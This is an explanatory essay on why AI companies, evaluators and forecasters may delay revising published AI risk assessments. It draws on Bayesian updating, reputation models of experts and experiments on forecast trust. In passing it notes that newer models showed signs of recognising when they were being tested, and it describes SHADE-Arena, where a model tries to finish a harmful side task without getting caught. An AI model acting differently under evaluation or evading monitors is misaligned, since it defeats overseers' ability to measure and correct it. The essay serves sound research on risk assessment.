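# Institutional incentives against updating published AI risk assessments

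## What a published AI risk assessment is and what revising it involves

An AI risk assessment is a published judgment, with reasons, of how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm. Most assessments end in a verdict such as "very low", "low" or "threshold not met", though some give a probability instead. AI companies write them about their own models, outside evaluators check the companies' work, and forecasters estimate the danger from AI more broadly. Their subject changes quickly. A model that looked harmless in testing may turn out, after three months of use, to do things nobody tested for. The author then has to decide whether to revise the assessment in public.

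Economists and psychologists have long studied why experts put off decisions like revising an assessment. An author who waits may be protecting a reputation or a product, or may have good reason to think the new evidence is weak. Telling these apart requires knowing exactly what the author published, because an assessment has several parts and one can change without the others.

### Who publishes what

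The document a company publishes most often is the system card, which accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safety findings. Many of those findings concern thresholds, the levels of capability or risk that trigger extra duties under the company's safety framework. The framework is its published policy on which capabilities call for which precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026).

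Risk reports are rarer and broader. They cover all of a company's models together, including some that only its staff use. They assess safeguards as well as capabilities, so a verdict can worsen because a safeguard failed, even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contained four verdicts. The company rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same verdict on help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. The verdict was "very low" for automated research and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons.

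Evaluators are outside bodies that test models or review what companies write about them. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the automated-research part of that February report and published its opinion in May. It agreed with the "very low" rating but did not think the report had shown it to be correct.

Forecasts are usually numerical. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert opinion, with 272 experts. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10% by 2030. Other forecasters repeat their surveys on the same subject, which makes changes of mind easier to see. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asks AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the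 public about topics that include an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. New evidence can quickly make such forecasts out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a case in which 46 biosecurity and biology experts expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, and later testing found that it already had.

### Four things that can change

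The verdict is the part of a risk assessment that makes news. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against what its developers or the law would accept) from "very low" to "low". Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Verbal labels cover a wide range, so an estimate can change considerably while its label stays the same. In an April update, Anthropic had already said the risk was higher than for earlier models but kept the label "very low".

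An assessor's confidence is separate from the level of risk, since someone can judge a risk to be small and be either sure of it or mostly guessing. Anthropic (2025) stated the two separately in a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, calling the risk "very low" and saying it was "reasonably confident" in that judgment, although its staff could not agree on a number. A single label that reflects both is harder to interpret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), concluded that the claims in the August report led to "very low", but that Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had grown less certain. His account is compatible with Axios's, since incidents can make a company less sure of its methods, but a reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether Anthropic had found more danger or become less certain. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom)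 for AI Risk*, makes a related complaint about forecasters, arguing that little empirical evidence supports their probabilities of AI catastrophe and that analysts have other ways to express uncertainty than a single probability.

The evidence for an assessment's conclusion can also fail without changing the conclusion. Replacing that evidence is a revision too, if the author publishes the change. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the February report alone. Part of the report's case was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the rating because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

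The evidence in a risk assessment can also be older than the assessment itself. Anthropic finalized the pilot report on Opus 4 on October 26, 2025, but the report rested largely on evidence up to August 20. Between those dates, two newer Claude models showed signs of recognising when they were being tested, which was a reason for caution about the methods the report relied on. Anthropic mentioned this in a footnote and placed both models outside the report's scope.

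The last thing that can change is the threshold, and this change is the easiest to mistake for something else. "Threshold not met" is a comparison between an estimate and a threshold, so changing either one can change the verdict. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60 on some capability scale and measures a model at 55, so the verdict is "not met". Six months later, better tests put the model at 70, but the company has meanwhile raised the threshold to 80, so the verdict is still "not met". Anyone following only the verdicts would miss the 15-point rise in the estimate. Raising the threshold can also turn "met" into "not met" with no new evidence, which makes it look as though the company has found its model safer than it thought.

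The change log in Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), goes back to 2023 and records several changes to the company's risk thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running unaided, into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing but no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically. The company had decided that the capability, at the level originally described, did not need them. In May 2026 it reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for the scarce specialists such a project would need. It also reworded its threshold for AI-accelerated research more than once that year.

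None of this is improper in itself. A company that set a threshold early, knowing little, may well have set it in the wrong place. Mowshowitz thought the new weapons wording described a reasonable main scenario, though he worried about considering only that scenario. More broadly, he expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. A series of verdicts therefore means little to anyone studying revision until they have checked that the same wording applied throughout.

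### How far new evidence should move a verdict

Whether an assessor revises too slowly depends on how much revision the evidence called for, and the standard answer comes from Bayes' rule. Take an assessor who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has crossed some dangerous threshold. A new test gives a positive result 60% of the time if the model has crossed it and 10% of the time if it has not. After a positive result,

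P(crossed | positive) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.012 / 0.110 ≈ 10.9%.

Among a thousand such models, 20 would have crossed the threshold, and 12 of those would test positive. Of the 980 that had not crossed it, 98 would also test positive, so 12 of the 110 models testing positive would have crossed the threshold. The other 890 would test negative, and 8 of them would have crossed it, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 0.9%.

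A positive result therefore justifies raising the estimate from 2% to more than 10%, but it is still much more likely that the model has not crossed the threshold. An assessor who keeps the estimate at 2%, or who announces that the threshold has probably been reached, has misjudged the result.

Before the test, the assessor expects a positive result with probability 11% and a negative one with probability 89%. The average of the two possible revised estimates, weighted by these probabilities, equals the current estimate: 0.11 × 10.9% + 0.89 × 0.9% = 2%. This holds for any test. An assessor who expects the coming evidence to raise the estimate on average already has a reason to raise it today. A well-calibrated assessor therefore expects the next revision to average zero. Statisticians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

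People often omit "on balance", but it matters because a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. In the example, a small fall is far more likely than a rise, but the rise would be much larger. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) stresses this point and gives a case in which a rise is more likely. Someone is 80% sure that a future model will be alarmingly capable, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. That person's estimate today should be 42%, and it has an 80% chance of rising to 50%. So a company that raises its risk estimate three times in a row has not necessarily been slow to update. The rule does forbid a large rise that the assessor thought likely all along. Carlsmith points out that nobody should give more than a one-in-ten chance to their own estimate later growing tenfold.

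The rule can be tested over a long record of forecasts. One test checks whether the level of a belief predicts its next change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test, which comes from He and colleagues, to AI agents. A slope of zero fits rational updating, a positive slope means that beliefs keep drifting the way they already lean, and a negative slope indicates overreaction. Another test compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty it removes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) explains that for a Bayesian, the expected squared change in a probability p must equal the expected fall in p(1 − p). Both come to about 0.00098 in the example above. A forecaster is underreacting if the squared changes in their estimates are, on average, smaller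 than the falls in p(1 − p).

Both methods need a series of numbers, and preferably many series. Forecasters supply these, but companies that publish "very low" and then "low" do not, so the argument about company verdicts has to rely on cruder evidence about what the company knew, when it knew it, and what it published next.

### Why a revision may come late

Five pressures seem most likely to discourage revision. First, experts may stick to a verdict to protect their reputations, fearing that a change would make the original look careless. Second, people who have acted on a judgment may want to justify it to themselves, and so interpret later evidence in its favour. Third, a verdict of "threshold met" can oblige a company to adopt expensive safeguards or even to pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, in its case for rewriting its framework, cited the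 incentive this had created not to declare thresholds reached. Fourth, bad news can bring lawsuits, lost customers and official questions. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called what Anthropic had disclosed about several security incidents "troubling on its own terms". Fifth, revising takes work. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

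These causes should produce different patterns of revision. Duties and legal exposure mostly discourage revisions that raise the estimated risk. Reputation, self-justification and a shortage of staff time can hinder revisions in either direction.

People can be slow to update even without an institution's influence. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths and asked them for probabilities. People overreacted to signals that are right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. Applying the fitted curve to the AI test above is a stretch, because the subjects started from even odds, but if it held, a typical person would respond to the positive result by moving from 2% to about 7% instead of 10.9%. An individual with nothing to lose might therefore fall about a third short of the right figure, and that shortfall should not be attributed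 to the institution.

An assessor may also have good reason to hold an estimate steady, because the evidence may be noisy. People overreact to weak signals, so an assessor who barely changes an estimate after one odd result may be doing better than the critics. But noisy evidence still justifies a small revision rather than silence until the matter is settled. A second positive result, if truly independent of the first, would raise the estimate from 10.9% to about 42%, and an assessor who had published nothing in between would seem to have jumped there from 2%.

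Users may need a risk assessment to stay stable, because a customer or regulator who plans around its verdict cannot replan every week. Anthropic had a similar aim in July 2026 when it let its risk reports describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. It said it wanted the reports to be thorough and to stay applicable for several months. A report can therefore be out of date when it comes out. Mowshowitz remarked of the August report that a month-old picture, unremarkable a year earlier, now seemed quite old.

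New evidence may have no bearing on a particular verdict. In its February report, Anthropic listed observations that would undercut its argument about sabotage if they turned up in a later model. One was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to finish a harmful side task without getting caught. Another was training that included at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. A model that improved only at chemistry would meet neither condition, so Anthropic could reopen its verdict on weapons without revisiting the one on sabotage.

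## Economic models of experts who are judged on what they said before

Concern for reputation can delay a revision. Economists have studied this pressure by itself, in models where an expert wants only to be seen as good at her job and has no product to protect or lawsuit to fear. In these models, that concern alone can stop her from reporting what she believes.

A forecaster who wants to seem well informed can have a reason to shade even a single forecast towards what the public already expects. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, trace this incentive to information that everyone already has. Suppose the public expects a quantity to be 10, a forecaster's private evidence suggests 30, and the two deserve equal weight. Her honest forecast is 20. Clients who trust her can infer from it that her private evidence suggested 30. But she expects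 the truth to be about 20, so she expects that evidence to look about 10 too high once the truth is known. She would seem better informed if clients thought her evidence had suggested 20, and she can make them think so by forecasting 15.

Clients who recognize this stop taking the forecaster's number at face value. In the end, she can credibly tell them only whether her evidence was above or below the public expectation, and the rest of what she knows is lost. A contest in which the most accurate forecaster gets nearly all the attention has the opposite effect because it rewards exaggeration.

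### Why a weaker expert defends her first report

Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, adds a second report. A client wants to know whether a project is good or bad, and both are equally likely at first. An expert receives a piece of private evidence and reports whether it suggests the project is good or bad. Later she receives a second, more reliable piece and reports again. The client then decides whether to invest, after which everyone learns the truth. The expert knows whether she is able or weaker, but the client does not. An able expert has better evidence than a weaker one. The expert's next fee depends on how able she now seems. The client cannot write a contract that pays for correct reports, so reputation is the expert's only incentive.

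Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, uses almost the same set-up and gives a formula for the fee. Once the truth is known, the expert earns the probability that she is able, given her record:

perceived ability = ω × P(record | able) / [ω × P(record | able) + (1 − ω) × P(record | weaker)]

Suppose ω, the share of experts who are able, is one half. Able experts' first piece of evidence is right 80% of the time and their second 95%, while for weaker experts the figures are 55% and 60%. Suppose also that all experts report each piece honestly, and so change their report whenever the second piece contradicts the first. An able expert is then right both times with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, and a weaker one with probability 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%. An expert who was right both times is therefore able with probability 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.33), or about 0.70.

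| First report, second report | Able experts with this record | Weaker experts with this record | Perceived ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 76% | 33% | 0.70 |
| Right, wrong | 4% | 22% | 0.15 |
| Wrong, right | 19% | 27% | 0.41 |
| Wrong, wrong | 1% | 18% | 0.05 |

When a weaker expert's second piece of evidence contradicts her first, the chance that her first report was right is 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.27), about 45%, so she thinks she was probably wrong. If she repeats the report, she has a 45% chance of a reputation of 0.70 and a 55% chance of 0.05, for an average of 0.342. If she revises it, she has a 45% chance of 0.15 and a 55% chance of 0.41, for an average of 0.297. Repeating a report she no longer believes therefore raises her expected reputation by about 0.045. She accepts slightly worse odds of being right because being right from the start would give her a much better reputation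 than being right at the second attempt.

An able expert in the same position has much stronger reason to trust her new evidence, and she sees only a 17% chance that her first report was right. Her reputation would average 0.16 if she repeated the report and 0.37 if she revised it, so repeating it would lower her average reputation by about 0.20.

Clients will stop believing that everyone revises honestly. As weaker experts repeat their first reports more often, clients become less impressed by repetition and think better of revision. This continues until a weaker expert is indifferent between repeating and revising. With these numbers, the result is a real but modest distortion, in which she stands by her first report in about 15% of the cases where her evidence conflicts.

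Li gives a far worse case, in which only one expert in a thousand is able. An able expert's first piece of evidence is right 95% of the time, and her second is always right. A weaker expert's first piece is worthless, and her second is right 90% of the time. When the two conflict, the weaker expert still repeats her first report half the time. Clients lose good evidence because nearly all experts are imitating the rare able ones.

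Which experts defend their first report depends on whose evidence improves more. In the worked example, able experts' evidence improves much more, so they revise. Li shows that if weaker experts' evidence improves more, and able experts' first reports are accurate enough, able experts also repeat their first reports and weaker experts have to do the same. The client then learns nothing from the second report. The same thing happens if the second piece of evidence is no more reliable than the first.

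Lukyanov adds a bonus that the client pays for a correct final report, but it must be large to stop weaker experts from repeating themselves. The weaker expert thinks that revising raises her chance of a correct final report by only 10 percentage points, from 45% to 55%, so the bonus favours revision by only about a tenth of its size. To outweigh the reputational gain of 0.045 from repeating, the bonus must exceed about 0.445, on a scale where 1 is the value of being thought certainly able. With Lukyanov's own parameter values, which are a little different, the threshold is between 0.40 and 0.43. A smaller bonus makes weaker experts repeat themselves less often but doesn't stop them altogether.

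### When a change of mind looks good

Clients often have to judge an expert before anyone knows the truth. In the worked example, with honest reporting, an able expert's two reports agree 77% of the time and a weaker expert's agree 51% of the time. The common suspicion of people who change their minds is therefore justified in this example, since a client who has seen only the reports would put the chance that the expert is able at 0.60 if she repeated herself and 0.32 if she changed her mind.

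Li's main result is that this suspicion can be wrong. If weaker experts defend their first reports often enough, their reports will agree more often than those of able experts, and a change of mind becomes a sign of ability. With these numbers, a weaker expert would have to stand by her first report in more than 53% of conflicts. Li shows that she may do so when the rewards are top-heavy. A client who faces ruin from a wrong decision may act only on advice from someone very probably able, and pay everyone else little or nothing. A weaker expert then has little to lose by being wrong twice and much to gain by being right twice, so she gambles on her first report. An able expert is less drawn to this gamble because she trusts her new evidence.

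Li expects clients to value changes of mind in decisions about wars, political reforms and preparations for natural disasters, and to value consistency in routine work such as short-term demand forecasts. By that reasoning, clients would also value changes of mind about AI catastrophe. But the argument assumes that the audience understands why weaker experts repeat themselves, and it takes experiments to find out whether real audiences do.

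Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, present an older model with a less hopeful result. A manager makes successive investment decisions on a project while others judge how well the manager learns. To look like a fast learner, the manager at first exaggerates what new information shows, but eventually becomes too conservative and will not change course when the information warrants it. This result does not depend on top-heavy rewards.

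Li explains why the two models reach different conclusions. In Prendergast and Stole's model, the manager has no stake in what people believed before the project began, so a bold first move away from those beliefs suggests that the manager has good information. Any later move admits that an earlier decision was wrong, which always hurts the manager's reputation. In Li's model such an admission can help, because experts differ in how fast their evidence improves, and a change of mind can show that an expert's evidence has improved a lot. Li's expert also gives an honest first report, though she may defend it later, whereas Prendergast and Stole's manager overstates the case at first, so the position that later proves hard to abandon was already too extreme.

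### One late report or two successive ones

An expert may be tempted to defend her first report, so the client could choose not to ask for one. Li finds that an expert who reports only once, after receiving all her evidence, honestly reports what the second piece shows, because only accuracy can then help her. However, the client never learns what the first piece showed.

Whether a client should ask for one late report or two successive ones depends on the experts and the decision. One late report is better when every expert asked for two would simply repeat the first, as can happen when weaker experts' evidence improves faster than that of able experts. It is also better when able experts are extremely rare. Two reports are better when experts would give both honestly, and often when the client needs to be very sure before acting, because two favourable reports may justify an investment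 that one would not.

The expert's first report is useful only if it goes on the record before the second piece of evidence arrives. If she is asked for both reports at the end, when she already has all her evidence, she will make both match the latest piece to look consistent as well as accurate.

Li's client can wait until the end to decide. Someone who has to act sooner would lose more by doing without the early report. Li also points out that asking for a single late report may not work, because the client may be unable to stop experts from volunteering early opinions.

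Having more than two reports complicates the incentives further. In a three-report version that Li describes, a weaker expert who defends her first report in the second may defend it again in the third, at the risk of being wrong three times. Foreseeing that risk can keep her honest in the second report. But if able experts' evidence improves sharply by the third report, she may become more willing to defend her first report in the second, knowing that she can still change her mind afterward.

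*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2017) examines how a client should decide whether to hire a forecaster after seeing her reports and the eventual outcome. The forecaster receives a series of signals about an event such as an election. A good forecaster's signals are more accurate than a bad one's, and both want the job. If the client could see the signals, it would make sense to reward consistency as well as accuracy, because a good forecaster's signals contradict one another less. But any forecaster can appear consistent by repeating herself. Deb and colleagues prove that the best non-random rule is to choose one date, hire the forecaster if her prediction on that date comes true, and ignore her other reports.

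The date of a prediction matters because a very early one rests on too little evidence to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, and a very late one is easy for everybody. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are each right 80% of the time, a bad forecaster's are each right 60% of the time, and both predict whatever most of their signals indicate. After one signal, the good forecaster is 20 percentage points more likely to be right. The gap reaches its maximum of 26 points after five signals (94% against 68%). After 21 signals it falls to about 17 points, because even the bad forecaster is usually right by then.

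Partly random rules can do better over long periods, but a client would struggle to prove that it had followed one. The single-date rule works even if the client cannot commit to it in advance. However, it is designed to find good forecasters, not to keep forecasts up to date. After the chosen date, a forecaster neither gains nor loses by reporting new evidence honestly.

### Showing forecasters what a colleague thinks

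Lukyanov mainly asks whether a forecaster should see a colleague's first report before revising her own. The weaker expert described earlier, whose new evidence conflicts with her first report, thinks that report is 45% likely to be right. If she learns that a colleague's first report agreed with hers, that probability rises to about 63%, and her gain from repeating herself rises from 0.045 to about 0.21. She now has an honest reason to stand by her report. The client still loses information, because he will see the colleague's report anyway and would have learned more if her second report had reflected her new evidence. An accuracy bonus makes this worse, since she now expects to earn it by repeating herself.

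Keeping colleagues' reports secret avoids the problem but leaves the expert's original temptation in place. Lukyanov proposes that, until the final reports are in, the organiser show her some of the agreements and none of the disagreements. Hearing nothing is then mild evidence that the colleague disagreed. If the organiser reveals enough agreements, a weaker expert who hears nothing will follow her new evidence. In the worked example, revealing about 45% of them is enough. Revealing more only adds cases in which she feels confirmed. Lukyanov proves that, for a range of accuracy levels, revealing just enough agreements yields more correct decisions than any other policy for revealing agreements and disagreements. With two colleagues, the organiser doesn't need to choose at random which agreements to reveal and can send a confirmation only when both agree with her.

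The benefit is small. In Lukyanov's illustration, the share of correct decisions rises from about 78.9% when she always sees the colleague's report to 79.2% under the selective rule. The improvement over complete secrecy is larger, at more than one percentage point.

Even these gains depend on the two possible mistakes being equally harmful. When missing one outcome does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, Lukyanov finds that complete secrecy serves the client better than the selective rule. The imbalance is at least that large for catastrophic risks. The selective rule also works only if the client can wait for the complete file, so it does not help when a disagreement calls for an urgent test. The forecasters' errors must also be independent. Two AI assessors who rely on the same tests can agree and both be wrong, and each may then treat the other's agreement as a reason to discount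 new evidence.

### A laboratory test

These models are hard to test on real forecasts because researchers can rarely see what a forecaster privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, therefore used a laboratory game in which they controlled the evidence. A computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core from one of two urns. In one urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other it revealed nothing about the core. A reporter saw only the shell and named a colour. An evaluator then saw the report and the core and judged how likely it was that the ball had come from the urn with matching shells and cores. Reporters earned more the higher that judgment was, so they were paid for seeming well informed.

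Blue cores were more common than orange ones, and reporters could misreport only by calling an orange shell blue. When 60% of cores were blue, an orange shell meant a 33% chance that the core was blue, and honesty was the better choice if the evaluator trusted the reporter. When 80% were blue, an orange shell still meant a 57% chance that the core was blue, and a reporter concerned with her reputation should have said blue.

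The 94 participants played 64 rounds, and reporters chose a plan before seeing each shell. After experiencing both settings, reporters chose to misreport 51% of the time when six cores in ten were blue and 63% of the time when eight in ten were. The theory predicts more misreporting in the second setting. The amount of misreporting in the first is harder to explain, because honest reporting scored 2.4 points higher there on the evaluators' 100-point scale. In the second setting, misreporting scored about 10 points higher.

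About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both settings, and another 30% were mostly honest in both, even where honesty cost them money. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a computer that took every report at face value, reporters in the first setting learned to be honest. Reporters may therefore misreport partly because they do not expect human evaluators to reward honesty.

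This is good evidence that people suppress surprising information to protect a reputation, at least for small sums in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about revision, because nobody in the game had an earlier report to defend. But if a published verdict of "very low" becomes what everyone expects, an assessor with new evidence against it is in much the same position as a reporter holding an orange ball. The result suggests that the more firmly people believe the verdict, the less likely she is to report that evidence.

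### How well the models fit AI risk assessments

All these models assume that the truth eventually comes out. If it never did in the worked example, clients would have only the two reports to judge by. If they expected honesty, they would rate an expert at 0.60 for repeating herself and 0.32 for revising. Even the able expert, who is 83% sure that her new evidence is right, would gain about 0.28 by ignoring it. She would revise only if the chance of the truth emerging were above about 58%. Deb and colleagues make the more general point that, without a public outcome, a client cannot tell good forecasters from bad ones, because a bad forecaster can imitate any pattern of reports.

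Events may never show which estimate of catastrophic risk was more accurate. If one assessor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%, and no catastrophe follows, both remain credible. If one does follow, there may be nobody left to judge them. Li's optimistic result, that changing one's mind can be a sign of talent, therefore applies less well to the verdicts that matter most. It applies better to narrower judgments about what a model can do, because later tests can settle them. For example, the experts who expected AI to match top virology teams only after 2030 found out fairly soon that they were wrong.

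The models also describe one person, whereas institutions sign most AI risk assessments. The employee who wrote the first assessment may have left by the time new evidence arrives, and the successor may be glad to correct it. But outsiders will judge the institution on both the original and the correction, because its name is on both.

In Li's main model, an able expert revises because she has well-founded confidence in her new evidence. Li shows that if experts do not know their own ability, consistency always counts as a sign of talent and changing one's mind never does. A company measuring dangers that nobody has measured before can hardly be certain that its methods are good, so it may be closer to this second case. Li also finds that an expert reports honestly when her pay rises steadily with her perceived ability and the client is already almost certain that she is able, because a single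 record can barely change the client's opinion.

In Li's model, experts also revise only if later evidence is better than earlier evidence. A company probably learns more about an AI model from months of real use than from the tests it ran before release. Repeating those tests on newer models may not produce better evidence if the models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. An assessor could then have good reason to give the later results little weight, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that caution from an attempt to protect the first verdict.

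Finally, the experts in these models do not care what the client decides. Meloso and colleagues call this professional advice and distinguish it from partisan advice, in which the adviser wants a particular decision. A company assessing its own AI model gives both kinds, because it wants people to trust its judgment and also wants to sell the model.

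## Experiments on how audiences judge people who change their forecasts

Real audiences seem less sophisticated than the clients in Li's model, who can recognise a change of mind as a sign of ability. In most experiments with successive forecasts, people trust a forecaster a little less for changing a forecast and considerably less for being wrong. Which penalty matters more to her depends on how sure she is of her new evidence. It also depends on whether she is abandoning a course of action or correcting a factual claim, because people judge the two differently.

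### Trust in two successive snow forecasts

Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) compared the two penalties in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*. Weather forecasters had long worried that changing a forecast would confuse the public, but there was little experimental evidence on how such changes affect trust. Burgeno's doctoral thesis (2022), *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, reports their three experiments in full and adds a fourth.

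The participants, psychology students at the University of Washington, advised schools on whether to close for snow. They were told to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. In each round they saw a Monday forecast of Wednesday's snowfall and then a Tuesday forecast, decided, and learned how much snow had fallen. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for keeping one open in heavy snow, and could earn cash for the points they had left. They rated their trust after each forecast and after the outcome, on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

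After exclusions, the three experiments had 363, 162 and 158 participants. Each participant played 24 rounds, of which 16 counted. Tuesday's forecast repeated Monday's in eight of those rounds and differed from it by one or two inches in the other eight. In each set of eight, Tuesday's forecast was exactly right four times and two inches off four times. Each error put the forecast on the wrong side of the six-inch line, so a participant who followed it made the wrong decision.

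| Tuesday's forecast | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Trust, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Monday's and was right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and was right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Repeated Monday's and was wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and was wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

On average, a change of forecast lowered trust by 0.14 points in the first experiment, 0.20 in the second and 0.35 in the third. An error lowered it by 0.42, 0.39 and 0.45, respectively. The two effects were closest in the third experiment, which was in one respect the fairest comparison because it was the only one in which every change of forecast crossed the six-inch line. Every error crossed that line in all three experiments.

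Forecasters who turned out to be wrong gained little trust by being consistent. In the first experiment, trust in a wrong forecast was 2.96 if it repeated Monday's and 2.90 if it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also trusted a forecaster less for sticking to a wrong forecast than for changing to a right one. That difference was clear in the first two experiments, but in the third it was only 0.10 and could have been chance. Burgeno and Joslyn therefore advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

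### When updating pays

A forecaster deciding on Tuesday whether to update knows that new evidence has moved her estimate, but not which forecast will prove right. If she cares only about her audience's trust, the averages in the table can be used to estimate roughly how sure she should be of the new forecast before she updates.

The third experiment fits her choice best, because in its rounds with a wrong change, Monday's abandoned forecast turned out to be right. Suppose she thinks the new forecast is right with probability q and that otherwise the old one is. Then

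expected trust if she updates = 3.21q + 2.89(1 − q)

expected trust if she repeats = 3.11q + 3.70(1 − q)

Updating raises a forecaster's expected trust rating only when q, the probability that her new forecast is right, is above about 0.89. If she updates, she gains 0.10 points if the new forecast is right and loses 0.81 if the old one was. A forecaster who is 70% sure of her new evidence can expect a rating of 3.11 if she updates and 3.29 if she keeps quiet, although her audience would be better off with the update.

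The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.65 for the first experiment and 0.75 for the second, though it fits the second less well because neither forecast was right in the rounds with a wrong change. These figures are imprecise. The margin of error on the crucial 0.10 runs from slightly below zero to about 0.27, but even at 0.27 the forecaster would need to be 75% sure.

Burgeno and Joslyn's results are compatible with an incentive to hold back revisions. Audiences penalize being wrong more than changing a forecast, but a forecaster who changes is certain to be penalized for it and may also turn out to be wrong. This resembles the pattern in Li's model. In the worked example based on that model, the weaker expert gave her new evidence a 55% chance of being right, so she would do better to repeat her forecast by the figures from any of the three experiments. The able expert gave hers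 an 83% chance, so she would do better to revise by the figures from the first two experiments, but not by those from the third.

Participants also rated their trust before they learned the outcome. They trusted changed forecasts less than repeated ones by 0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points in the three experiments. Burgeno and Joslyn had expected consistency to matter more at this stage, because Falk and Zimmermann had found in 2017 that people treat agreement between two estimates from one source as a sign of skill. But relative to how much the ratings varied, the loss of trust was smaller than after the outcome. Events may never show whether an estimate of catastrophic AI risk was accurate, in which case only the loss of trust before the outcome applies.

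### What an audience learns from a change

Participants gave changed forecasts lower ratings even though they understood them well enough. They treated the second forecast almost as a replacement for the first. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own snowfall estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by at most 0.13 inches.

Participants also took the change as a sign of uncertainty. In the first experiment, the range of snowfall that would not surprise them averaged 3.53 inches after a changed forecast and 3.35 after a repeated one. In the second, when the final forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. Monday's forecast was two inches higher in half of the changed cases and two inches lower in the other half, so the average forecast was no higher than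 in the unchanged cases. A forecaster who hides a change therefore hides a sign that the outcome is uncertain.

The distrust did not seem to build up. Each of four fictitious companies either changed its forecast in all six consecutive rounds or never changed it. If changes damaged a company's reputation, trust should have fallen over those rounds. Burgeno and Joslyn found a significant trend in only one of 24 such sequences. Six rounds are too few to prove much, but participants may have been judging each forecast rather than the company that issued it.

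Disagreement between two sources may damage trust less than one source changing its forecast. Burgeno describes a 2021 experiment with Su and Joslyn in which two forecasters gave different figures on the same day. Participants roughly averaged the two, and the disagreement did not reduce their trust. Burgeno suggests that people blame a disagreement between sources on an uncertain situation but hold a single source responsible for contradicting itself. If so, an evaluator can challenge a company's verdict with less loss of trust than if the company challenged its own earlier one.

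### Why people who stay the course earn trust

Other experiments have found that refusing to change course can be rewarded. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) studied escalation of commitment, which means continuing or increasing support for a decision after evidence that it is failing. The idea for the study came from their executive-education students, who defended their own escalation and argued that abandoning a commitment does political harm, especially in diplomacy, that economic models leave out.

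In the first experiment, 429 American adults read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of the work on a product when a competitor launched a better one. Depending on the version, the executive either spent the money to finish the product or abandoned it. Readers rated the executive who continued higher for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). That executive also scored higher for ability (4.13 against 3.97), but this difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Readers also found the persistent executive funnier, which suggests that some of the effect was general goodwill.

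The second experiment tested these impressions with real money. Each of 602 participants received a small bonus and could send any part of it to a partner, who would receive three times that amount and decide how much to give back. Participants believed that their partner had already faced the executive's choice. They sent 60% of the bonus to partners who had supposedly completed the product and 47% to those who had supposedly abandoned it, a difference that Dorison and colleagues report as 29% more money.

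In the third experiment, 1,589 people took the partner's role and chose whether to complete the product or cut their losses. Those who completed it gave back 35% of their money, and those who cut their losses gave back 31%. The extra trust therefore had some basis, though a gap of four percentage points is a weak guide to any one person's character. Participants were about equally likely to complete the product whether or not the other player would see their choice.

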